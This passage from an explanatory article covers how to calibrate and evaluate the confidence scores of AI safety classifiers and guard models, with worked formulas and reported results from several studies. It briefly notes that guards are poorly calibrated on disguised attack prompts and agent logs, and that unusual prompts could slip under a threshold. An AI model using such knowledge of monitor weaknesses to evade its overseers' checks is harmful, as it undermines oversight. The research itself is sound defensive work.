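After such a correction, a dashboard that used to show mostly scores above 0.9 may show mostly scores between 0.5 and 0.7. If only 71 of every 100 verdicts at 0.94 were right, 0.71 is the accurate score for them, and the fit would choose a T of about 3 for those verdicts. Many scores near 0.55 may likewise be accurate, because the classifier has little evidence about those cases. Users may still think that the correction has damaged the classifier. The company also has to convert its thresholds. A threshold of 0.9 on the old scores corresponds to 0.68 on the new ones, and a company that left it at 0.9 would flag only conversations that used to score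 above 0.998.

The fitted temperature T depends less on verdicts with scores near 0.55 than on those with high scores. At the best T, the differences between outcome and new confidence, each multiplied by the verdict's logit, add up to zero. A difference at 0.94 therefore counts nearly 14 times as much as the same difference at 0.55. In the table, the many overconfident verdicts at 0.97 lead to a T of 1.49, which lowers 0.55 to 0.53 even though 62% of the verdicts at 0.55 were right. With only 100 verdicts at that score, the gap between 55% and 62% may be due to chance, but a company that acts on scores in this range should check their calibration separately.

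Temperature scaling also cannot shift all scores up or down together, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is. The method therefore cannot correct the scores of a classifier trained on balanced data and then used where 2% of conversations are high risk.

Mattei and Loureiro point out that the method also fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration cases. The fit then keeps improving as T approaches zero, which pushes every score to 0 or 1. This can easily happen with small sets. If 2% of verdicts are wrong, a random set of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no mistakes. They suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that the correction can never make the classifier more confident.

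### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed in 2001, sorts the calibration cases into score ranges and replaces each score with the share of positive cases in its range:

new score = positive cases in the range / all cases in the range

The method assumes nothing about the shape of the miscalibration, but each range needs enough cases. Estimating ten ranges to within 5 percentage points takes up to 3,800 labelled cases, spread evenly over the ranges. The new scores also jump at the boundaries between ranges, so 0.599 and 0.601 can get quite different new scores while 0.51 and 0.59 get the same one. A lower range can also get a higher new score than the range above it by chance, as in the table, where verdicts originally scored 0.55 now score higher than those originally scored 0.65.

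Isotonic regression, from a 2002 paper by Zadrozny and Elkan, rules out such reversals. It looks for the function m that never decreases as the score rises and that minimises

Σ (outcome − m(score))²

The usual algorithm sorts the cases by score, from lowest to highest, and starts with each outcome, 0 or 1, as its own block. When a block has a higher average than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and gives every case in them the average of their outcomes. It repeats this until no block has a higher average than the next. In the table, it merges the groups with 62% and 60% right, and both get 0.61.

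*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) compares the common methods in an appendix and notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves order but overfits more easily than Platt scaling. This is especially a problem at the ends of the scale. If the three highest-scoring calibration cases are all harmful, isotonic regression gives a probability of 1 to every later case that scores at least as high as the lowest of the three. If even one of those later cases is harmless, the average logarithmic penalty is infinite. Centred isotonic regression assigns each block's average only to the middle of the block and draws straight lines between the middles, which removes most of the flat stretches that ordinary isotonic regression produces.

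Isotonic regression's flexibility is useful when the distribution of scores has an unusual shape. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested corrections on five classifiers that predict which telephone customers will leave. Isotonic regression worked best for four of them. Temperature scaling failed where giving extra weight to the rarer class in training had produced a distribution with two separate peaks.

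### Vector scaling for several classes

With three or more classes, temperature scaling divides every logit by the same T before applying softmax. At T = 3, the earlier scores of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55 for low, medium and high risk become 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. With three classes, a T above 1 moves the scores towards one third rather than one half, so 0.55 falls much further than it does with two classes.

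Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and shift:

new scoreₖ = e^(aₖzₖ + bₖ) / Σⱼ e^(aⱼzⱼ + bⱼ)

For three risk levels, this requires fitting six numbers. The method can raise "high" and lower "medium" at the same time, which a single temperature cannot do. It can also change the verdict. Sometimes the change is right, as when the base-rate correction turned a "high risk" verdict into "low risk", but with few labels the new verdicts may be worse than the old ones. Mattei and Loureiro prove that among maps that are linear in the logits, only temperature scaling always leaves the verdict unchanged.

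Matrix scaling lets every logit affect every new score. It requires fitting 12 numbers for three classes and about a million for 1,000 classes. In Berta and colleagues' comparison, plain matrix scaling overfitted and did little better than temperature scaling. A version that penalizes large coefficients, with the penalties adjusted to the number of classes and labels, came first on average. Its advantage appeared only with four or more classes. With three, fitting a smooth curve to each class separately worked at least as well.

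### Contextual calibration without labels

A company that has no labels yet can try contextual calibration, which Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021 to correct language models that favour some answers whatever the question. It gives the model an input without content, such as "N/A" or a single space, and records the scores. It then divides each later score by the matching content-free score and rescales the results to sum to 1:

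new scoreₖ ∝ scoreₖ / content-free scoreₖ

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to guard models. When the prompt was a single space, Meta's Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5%, leaving 24.5% for "unsafe". If the model then scores a real prompt 0.55 for "unsafe" and 0.45 for "safe", dividing by these content-free scores gives 0.55 / 0.245 = 2.24 and 0.45 / 0.755 = 0.60. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives a new "unsafe" score of 0.79.

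Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased model would give every class the same score on an empty input. This assumption is doubtful for safety classifiers, because an empty prompt really is harmless. WildGuard, a guard model, gave a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe. Contextual calibration treats this as bias and raises a harm score of 0.55 to 0.996. Liu and colleagues found that the method improved prompt scores for most of the guard models they tested, but not for WildGuard, and often made response scores worse.

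Batch calibration divides each class's score by that class's average over a batch of unlabelled real inputs, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This can distort the scores when harmful conversations are rare. If 2% of conversations are harmful and the scores are already calibrated, the average "unsafe" score is 0.02, and the method changes a correct score of 0.55 to 0.98. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method did poorly in their tests because the classes were unequal in size.

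### How the methods compare

Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tabular data, ranking the methods by how much each improved the Brier score on test cases. Ranking by expected calibration error would have favoured binning, which did well on that measure but often made the predictions worse overall. On two-class tasks, the best methods on average were Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared logit term to Platt's formula.

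How much correction helped depended heavily on the classifier. On two-class image tasks, uncorrected scores beat fewer than 20% of the competing methods. With older classifiers on tabular data, uncorrected scores beat about half, so correction made little difference.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, also found mixed results across 21 classifiers on two-class tabular data. Beta calibration improved the logarithmic score in 67% of cases and Platt scaling in 50%. Venn–Abers prediction gave the largest average improvement, 14%, but more than doubled the average computing time for predictions. It runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, once assuming the case is positive and once assuming it is negative, and combines the two results. Several of the strongest classifiers did worse after calibration, possibly because the calibration cases were taken out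 of the training data, which left fewer cases to learn from.

Neither comparison included language models that classify text, so their rankings may not hold for guard models. Platt scaling on logits is still a sensible first choice for a two-class safety classifier with a few hundred labels, because it can correct both overconfidence and a wrong base rate. Isotonic regression becomes more attractive with thousands of labels. If no method improves the Brier score on the test part, the company should keep the original scores.

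### Why calibration cannot improve discrimination

Correcting the scores of a two-class classifier with a strictly increasing map g leaves its AUROC exactly as it was:

1. AUROC depends only on which case scores higher in each pair of one positive and one negative case, with ties counting half.
2. If one case scores s and the other a lower t, then g(s) is greater than g(t), because g is strictly increasing. If s equals t, then g(s) equals g(t).
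3. Every pair therefore counts the same before and after the correction, and so does the total.

Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when a is positive, so both keep scores in the same order. Suppose a classifier gives half of all conversations 0.9 for high risk and the other half 0.1, but is right only 55% of the time in each half. Either method would change the scores to 0.55 and 0.45, giving the weak classifier from the discussion of discrimination. The Brier score improves from 0.37 to 0.2475, but the AUROC stays at 0.55 because calibration doesn't make the classifier better at separating high-risk conversations from the rest.

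Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it can create ties. Suppose four calibration cases, ordered from lowest to highest score, are harmless, harmful, harmless and harmful. The harmful case scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Isotonic regression merges the middle two cases, which turns the wrongly ordered pair into a tie and raises AUROC to 0.875. This gain applies only to the cases used for fitting. On new cases, merging also ties pairs that were in the right order, and AUROC often falls slightly. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns that small calibration sets can disrupt the ranking in this way. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, the average change in AUROC was less than one percentage point for every method.

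A calibration map cannot add information to a classifier's scores. Berta and colleagues call the part of a proper score that would remain after perfect calibration the refinement error, which a map can increase or leave unchanged but cannot reduce. If the scores rank conversations in the wrong order, reversing them can raise AUROC from 0.2 to 0.8, but this uses information the scores already contained. A map can also remove information. One that gives every conversation the base rate is calibrated but removes all discrimination, so a supplier that reports only a lower calibration error may have made its classifier useless.

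The proof does not extend to temperature scaling with three or more classes. Suppose one conversation scores 0.50 for high risk and 0.25 for both medium and low, and a second scores 0.48 for high, 0.51 for medium and 0.01 for low. At a temperature of 3, the first conversation's high-risk score becomes 0.39 and the second's becomes 0.44, so the second now ranks higher. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within each case, but it can change how cases rank on a given class's score. Any change in AUROC still comes from rearranging scores the classifier had already produced.

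Better discrimination requires more information or better use of it. The classifier could read the whole conversation instead of one message, or learn from more examples of the cases it confuses. More consistent labels also help, because contradictory labels teach a classifier to treat similar cases differently. A second signal, such as the number of earlier complaints about the account, can help too. Platt scaling with two inputs, σ(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + b), can reorder conversations and therefore raise AUROC. In the domestic abuse studies, models that used the questionnaire answers discriminated better than the officers' grades, an improvement that recalibrating the grades could not have produced.

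### Calibrating ordered risk levels

A company that sorts conversations into low, medium and high risk can calibrate its classifier's scores for two yes-or-no questions, whether a conversation is at least medium risk and whether it is high risk. If the classifier gives a conversation 0.15 for low, 0.30 for medium and 0.55 for high, the score is 0.85 (0.30 + 0.55) for the first question and 0.55 for the second. The company fits a separate calibration map for each question, using the same labelled conversations.

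Suppose Platt scaling gives a = 0.5 and b = −1 for "at least medium", and a = 0.5 and b = −2 for "high". The two scores become 0.47 and 0.13. Subtraction then gives the new score for each level:

- low = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53
- medium = 0.47 − 0.13 = 0.34
- high = 0.13

Fitting a separate map for each boundary between risk levels uses the order of the levels and concentrates the labels on the boundaries where the company's actions change. But separate maps can give inconsistent probabilities. If they gave "at least medium" a probability of 0.30 and "high" a probability of 0.35, the probability of medium risk would be −0.05.

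If calibration multiplies each logit by a and adds b, the score for "high" cannot exceed the score for "at least medium" as long as both use the same positive a and b for "high" is no greater than b for "at least medium". This works because the original logit for "high" is never above the one for "at least medium". Another solution is to calibrate the probability that a conversation is at least medium risk, and then, using only conversations that are, the probability that it is high risk. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a score for "high" that cannot exceed the score for "at least medium". The second calibration is fitted on fewer cases because it excludes every low-risk conversation.

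Some classifiers have the order built in. Roitman describes models that compute one number z for each text and compare it with a series of increasing cut-offs:

P(level m or higher) = σ(z − θₘ)

Because the cut-offs θₘ increase, the probabilities are always consistent with each other. Roitman cites evidence that such models overuse the middle of a five-point scale by 8 to 15% and underuse both ends. A safety classifier with this bias would assign too few cases to the most serious level. Refitting the cut-offs on labelled cases can correct the bias without retraining the model.

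### Rare harm and skewed samples

If 2% of conversations are high risk, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 high-risk ones, which is too few to fit a complicated calibration model. A company can find more high-risk conversations by choosing which ones to label, but how it chooses them affects the fit.

If a team selects the calibration sample by label, the fitted map needs the base-rate correction. For instance, a sample of 500 conversations that reviewers have already found harmful and 500 harmless ones has a base rate of 50%.

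Selecting by score is safer, because the share of harmful conversations at each score stays the same as in the full traffic. Suppose 300 of 10,000 conversations score 0.5 or more. The company labels all 300, plus a random 100 of the other 9,700. When it fits Platt scaling, each of those 100 should count 97 times, since it stands for 97 conversations. The resulting estimates are good for high scores but poor for low ones. If one of the 100 is high risk, the estimate is 97 missed conversations, but the true number could be between 2 and about 530.

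Selecting conversations by content introduces a bias that reweighting by score or class cannot fix. User complaints and keyword searches find some kinds of harm more easily than others, so among conversations that score 0.55, those found this way may be harmful far more often than the rest.

### Drift and recalibration

A calibration map goes out of date when the traffic, the definition of harm or the classifier changes. Roitman recommends collecting 50 to 200 labelled cases from the new traffic and refitting temperature or Platt scaling, and estimates that this typically removes 80 to 90% of the added calibration error.

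Fifty labels can correct a large error but not a small one. Even when half the cases are harmful, all the scores are near 0.5, and the fit only has to estimate the shift b, the standard error of b is about 0.28. A corrected score of 0.55 then has a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.68. If 2% of cases are harmful, a random sample of 50 would contain one harmful case on average, and often none.

Roitman also describes a proposal for "probability contracts" between the team that runs a classifier and the teams that use its scores. A contract sets the largest acceptable calibration error, the population it applies to, how often to check calibration and what to do if a check fails, such as sending every case to a stronger system.

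#### Raising the temperature on unusual inputs

Some changes are too sudden for new labels to arrive in time. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, raise the temperature whenever an input looks unusual. They tested the method on a small self-driving model car, where a classifier predicts from the camera image whether the car will stay on the track:

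T = T₀ × e^(w₁ρ + w₂δ)

T₀ is the temperature for normal conditions. The score ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how badly a second model reconstructs recent camera images. Poor reconstruction is a sign that the images differ from those the model was trained on. The score δ measures unusual steering and motion. Mao and colleagues fitted T₀ on normal drives, then the weights w₁ and w₂ on a mixture of normal and artificially distorted data. If T₀ is 1 and w₁ is 1.1, a ρ of 1 raises T to 3 and lowers a confidence score of 0.94 to 0.71.

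They tested it with darkness, blur, faulty steering and delayed processing, none of which were in the calibration data. Average calibration error was 0.274 without correction, 0.218 with ordinary temperature scaling, 0.184 with the best competing method and 0.116 with the new method. Part of the improvement came from averaging predictions over each image and eight slightly altered copies of it, which gave an error of 0.162 without any anomaly score. Adding δ to ρ made no significant difference.

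A text classifier could use a similar signal, such as how far a prompt is from its training examples. But the car was on the track in about half of the normal data, so moving scores towards 0.5 also moved them towards the base rate. Where harm is rare, the same rule would raise an unusual conversation's score from 0.02 to 0.21 and could send reviewers many odd but harmless messages. Pulling scores towards a base rate of 2% would lower an unusual conversation's score from 0.55 to 0.07, which would be dangerous if attackers write unusual prompts. The company would have to label some unusual conversations to learn how often they are harmful.

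### Training a classifier to give calibrated scores

Developers can also aim for calibration during training. If a language model earns a reward only for the right verdict, it earns the same at a confidence of 0.51 as at 0.99, so nothing discourages overconfidence. Roitman describes a method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, which bases the reward on a proper scoring rule. One version is

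reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the model's score and y is the outcome, 0 or 1. This is one minus the Brier penalty, so on average the model earns most by giving the true probability.

Such a reward does not guarantee calibration on new cases. Ordinary classifiers already train on the logarithmic score, which is also proper, and many are still overconfident. Guo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and found that, late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its logarithmic score on those images got worse. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve its training score only by becoming more confident, and it is then also more confident on new cases, where it is right less often. Developers therefore need to check calibration on fresh data, and often need to apply temperature scaling as well.

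Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, penalise overconfidence directly. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several forms, such as a single prompt, a long conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. For each form, training compares the guard model's confidence c with r, the average probability that the model gives the correct label on the other forms of the same case:

penalty = λ₁ × max(0, c − r − δ₁)² + λ₂ × max(0, r − c − δ₂)²

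The margins δ₁ and δ₂ allow small differences. The weight λ₁ on overconfidence is larger than λ₂ because people can review a case on which the model is too unsure, while a confident mistake may pass without review. If the model is 95% confident about a prompt but gives the correct label only 55% on average across other forms of the same request, the penalty lowers its confidence. Pham and colleagues report large gains in both accuracy and calibration on formats that were not in the training data. However, r measures consistency across versions of one case, not how often the model is right on cases with similar scores, so this training cannot replace a calibration check.

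*Safety Reconstructed* changes what the model predicts. In this method, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) train a guard model to predict the words of the text itself, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. The model hides random parts of the text and estimates how probable the hidden words are under each label. The score is the difference:

s = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

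The score s is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, the probability that the text is unsafe is σ(s), so s = 0.20 gives 0.55. For any other base rate, a company can add the logarithm of the prior odds to s before applying σ. Training combines two losses, one for telling the labels apart and one for predicting the words under the correct label. The second loss forces the model to account for the whole text, whereas an ordinary guard model can rely on a few suspicious words.

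Lek and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.0875 for their model, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard model. The formula gives exact probabilities only if the model's estimates for the text are exact, and small errors can add up over a long passage. If the estimates err towards "unsafe" by 0.02 per word, s is too high by 2 after 100 words, and a text that should score 0.55 scores 0.90. The first training loss counteracts such errors on texts like the training examples, but scores on other texts may still need one of the corrections above.

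## How well calibrated AI safety classifiers are

Researchers mostly find guard models overconfident. Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets of prompts and responses, using token probabilities to measure confidence. Each guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.144 and 0.285 on prompts and between 0.114 and 0.280 on responses. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 0.9.

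### Overconfidence in guard models

Calibration varied widely between the datasets in these averages. Llama Guard's ECE was 0.090 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 0.681 on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. An ECE that high on harmful requests probably means Llama Guard confidently called most of them safe.

Calibration was also poor on prompts that attackers had disguised to get past safeguards, and generally worse on these prompts than on the responses to them. WildGuard classified the disguised prompts well, with an F1 of 0.928, but its ECE was 0.349. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful cases that a classifier flags and the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. An F1 of 0.928 means that at most 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence alone cannot raise ECE above the share of wrong verdicts. If Liu and colleagues computed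 both figures in the usual way, much of the ECE must come from underconfidence, which means WildGuard gave low confidence to many correct verdicts.

ECE for responses depended on which model wrote them. For Llama Guard 2, it was 0.058 on responses from Qwen and 0.394 on responses from Zephyr. Splitting one dataset among ten response models leaves few cases for each, so chance explains some of this spread. Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on a single model's responses perform poorly on responses from other models.

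The prompt can also affect a verdict that should depend only on the response. When Liu and colleagues replaced every response with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 0.63 after safe prompts and 0.16 after unsafe ones. When Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses with unsafe prompts instead of safe ones, the share judged unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for their own LLaDA-Guard, the model that compares how well each label explains the text. A response's score of 0.55 may therefore mostly reflect the prompt.

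Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores with temperature scaling and contextual calibration. For temperature scaling, they fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest, a small set of safe and unsafe prompts, and used it on all the other datasets. The table shows average ECE for five of the guards.

| Guard | Prompts, uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Responses, uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
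|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.208 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.265 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.333 |

Temperature scaling usually helped a little, but it made MD-Judge worse. Even after the best correction, every guard's average ECE stayed above 0.11.

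### General-purpose models and guards on the same items

Temperature scaling worked much better in a later study. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six open general-purpose language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks. Roughly half the items were harmful. The benchmarks cover harmful requests, disguised prompts, toxic dialogue, moral judgements, hostile statements about groups, and harmless prompts that look dangerous. The models answered "A" to flag an item and "B" to leave it, and Hu computed confidence from the probabilities of the two letters.

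Hu reports that the six models averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy. Half the items were used to fit a temperature for each model, and the other half to test it.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 5.9 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
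| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 |

Temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. The gain was probably larger than in Liu and colleagues' tests because Hu fitted and tested each temperature on the same mix of benchmarks, while Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on XSTest and tested them on different data.

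All six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so stronger ones may do better. Hu also tested two newer OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged 9.7% of benign items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones, but Hu could not compute the same ECE for it because OpenAI's interface does not provide its token probabilities. GPT-4.1 mini had an ECE of 0.146.

#### Opposite mistakes

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items, including a person's account of how hard and freeing it was to come out to their parents. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

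Part of this difference comes from which letter means "flag". When Hu swapped the letters so that "B" meant flag, Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On moral judgements, the swap cut OLMo's miss rate from 80% to 2% but raised its false-alarm rate from 3% to 73%. These error rates depend on the instructions as well as the model, so a company that rewrites the instructions needs to measure them again.

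#### Why low ECE went with the highest miss rate

Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because it ran at mixed numerical precision. Among the five ranked models, OLMo had the lowest ECE and the highest miss rate.

A model that is often wrong can still have a low ECE if its confidence is also low. OLMo was right on 68% of items and Llama on 54%. If both models were overconfident at every level, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus their ECE, which is about 80% for OLMo and 90% for Llama. OLMo's confidence was closer to its accuracy, but the model still missed more than half of the harmful items.

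Errors on harmful and benign items also partly cancelled out. OLMo's ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones. If it had been overconfident on both, its average confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by about 0.19, more than the overall ECE of 0.127. The figures fit overconfidence on harmful items and slight underconfidence on benign ones, which would make the gap (0.310 − 0.063) / 2 = 0.124, close to the overall ECE.

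A gap between confidence and accuracy within one true class does not prove miscalibration. The constant classifier is calibrated, yet it is right on every harmful case and wrong on every harmless one. A reviewer sees the verdict but doesn't know whether the case is harmful, so accuracy for each verdict is more useful. OLMo's error rates imply that its "flag" verdicts were right about 82% of the time on these balanced items, and its "do not flag" verdicts only about 63%.

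#### Passing unsure items to people

Hu also tested having people take over the half of the items on which a model is least confident. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Errors on all items | Errors on the most confident half | Errors on the least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 32.6% |
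| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 59.6% |

When people read half of the items, the error rate on those left to the model fell from 26% to 15% on average. Few companies can have people read that many. When people read only a fifth, the error rate fell to 21%. OLMo improved least despite its low expected calibration error (ECE), because its confidence scores were a poor guide to which verdicts were right, and temperature scaling cannot change that.

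The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. These ratings were better calibrated than token-probability confidence for every model, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.040 and 0.189, but they were worse at identifying mistakes. A company could use token probabilities to decide which items people should check and the written ratings to report probabilities.

### Strong classifiers with less reliable confidence

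Hu ran four guard models on six of the seven benchmarks, leaving out the moral judgements.

| System | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

All four guard models were better calibrated than the average general-purpose model and raised fewer false alarms, but two of them missed far more harmful content. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were harms it wasn't built to detect. WildGuard and Aegis each had an advantage on one benchmark that overlapped with their training data. On benchmarks without such overlap, the guards' average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.13.

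Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on seven datasets that they had not used to train LLaDA-Guard. The F1 in the table is an average over six of them, because the seventh contains only harmless prompts.

| Guard | F1 | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.85 | 0.0875 | 0.0845 | 0.3256 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.85 | 0.1091 | 0.1037 | 0.4786 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.83 | 0.1384 | 0.1129 | 0.4833 |
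| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.82 | 0.1181 | 0.1081 | 0.3528 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.78 | 0.0951 | 0.0984 | 0.4737 |

WildGuard matched LLaDA-Guard's F1, and Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe cases above safe ones better than any other guard, but both had less reliable confidence scores. Llama Guard 3 classified worse than either but had a lower ECE. Granite Guardian's much better logarithmic score suggests that it made fewer extremely confident mistakes.

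Much of WildGuard's disadvantage comes from the dataset of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard called 23% of them unsafe, and its ECE there was 0.238. Without that dataset, its average ECE would be 0.088, compared with 0.077 for LLaDA-Guard, 0.098 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.122 for Qwen3Guard. Lek and colleagues also tested their own model, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

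Small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.198 for WildGuard on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, while Lek and colleagues measured 0.080. The two teams may have used different instructions, software or versions of the data.

### Rewording and unfamiliar formats

A guard's score can change greatly when only the wording changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations.", only 0.41.

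One study tested six safety classifiers from three families on responses that a language model had reworded. When the original safety score was between 0.25 and 0.75, at least one rewording reversed the verdict for 24% to 83% of responses, depending on the classifier. When the original score was 0.75 or higher, this happened for less than 1%. Some reversals may be justified, because the model that checked whether the rewordings kept the original meaning was unreliable. On a test set rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close matches, although a stricter setting did better. The classifiers' scores also varied on sets of refusals that people had written and checked.

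Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score all versions of a response alike. For each set of rewordings, they computed a common target from the guard's own scores and penalised the distance from it, so the training required no human labels. How they computed the target depended on whether the scores were skewed. Using the plain average instead pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy.

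Calibration improved for four of the six guards, although the training did not aim at it. These are the ECE figures on BeaverTails, a set of prompts and responses with human labels:

| Guard | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.283 | 0.185 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.183 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.483 | 0.423 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.089 |
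| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.127 |

Pinneri and Louizos describe the improvement as up to 40%, but the largest reduction in these figures is 35%. Both Granite Guardian models started out fairly well calibrated and got worse. This training therefore seems to help overconfident guards, but it does not replace a calibration check. Adding temperature scaling reduced ECE further for all six models, to 0.120 for the smaller Llama Guard and 0.045 for the larger Granite Guardian.

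A change in input format can harm a guard's calibration more than a change in wording. Pham and colleagues tested six public guards on three benchmarks, which covered logs of AI agents' actions and cases to be judged by a policy supplied with the input. Every guard had an ECE above 0.30 on at least one of them. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.09 on eight ordinary tests with prompts and responses, but 0.49 on the agent logs, where its F1 was only 0.10. PolicyGuard, a guard for policy violations, had an ECE of 0.08 on one policy benchmark and 0.45 on the agent logs. Good calibration on chat prompts is therefore weak evidence that the same guard's confidence can be trusted when it monitors an agent.

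### Guards with more than two grades

Most of these studies reduce every verdict to safe or unsafe, even when the classifier has a middle grade. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines three grades: "unsafe" content is generally harmful in most scenarios, "safe" content is generally safe in most scenarios, and "controversial" content may or may not be harmful depending on the context or the application.

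Few training examples carried the middle label, "controversial", so the Qwen Team created more. It trained a strict and a lenient model on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then labelled a case "controversial" when the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks cases close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, which are not necessarily moderately harmful.

The report evaluates Qwen3Guard in two modes, counting "controversial" as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On ToxicChat, the largest version had an F1 of 0.69 in strict mode and 0.83 in loose mode. On Aegis, another set of prompts, it had 0.91 in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode. These results show how much F1 depends on how "controversial" is counted, but they don't measure how well the model distinguishes "controversial" from "unsafe".

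The same choice may explain why two calibration results differ on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Lek and colleagues found an ECE of 0.288 for the smallest Qwen3Guard in strict mode, while Pham and colleagues found 0.045. Lek and colleagues' F1 score of 0.66 is close to the Qwen Team's 0.67 for strict mode, while Pham and colleagues' 0.79 is close to the Qwen Team's 0.78 for loose mode. So Pham and colleagues probably counted "controversial" as safe, at least on this dataset.

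*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the boundaries between grades. Its benchmark, FlexBench, contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs. People sorted these into five grades from benign to extreme, starting from a language model's suggestions. A strict rule counts only benign items as safe, a moderate rule also allows low risk, and a loose rule allows everything up to moderate risk. On prompts, F1 fell by 19.2% from the best rule to the worst for Qwen3Guard and by 15.7% for BingoGuard, another guard with several grades, even though Ding and colleagues chose a new threshold for each rule.

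Some of that fall would occur with any classifier, because F1 drops when unsafe items become rarer, and half of the items are unsafe under the strict rule but only a quarter under the loose one. A classifier that always catches 90% of unsafe items and flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.90 under the strict rule and 0.82 under the loose one, a fall of 9%. The guards' larger falls suggest that they also have trouble separating moderate from high risk, but F1 also depends on how well they recognise benign items, which is easier. The grades are also uncertain, since the language model's suggestions matched human judgements on only 70% of prompts and 63% of responses.

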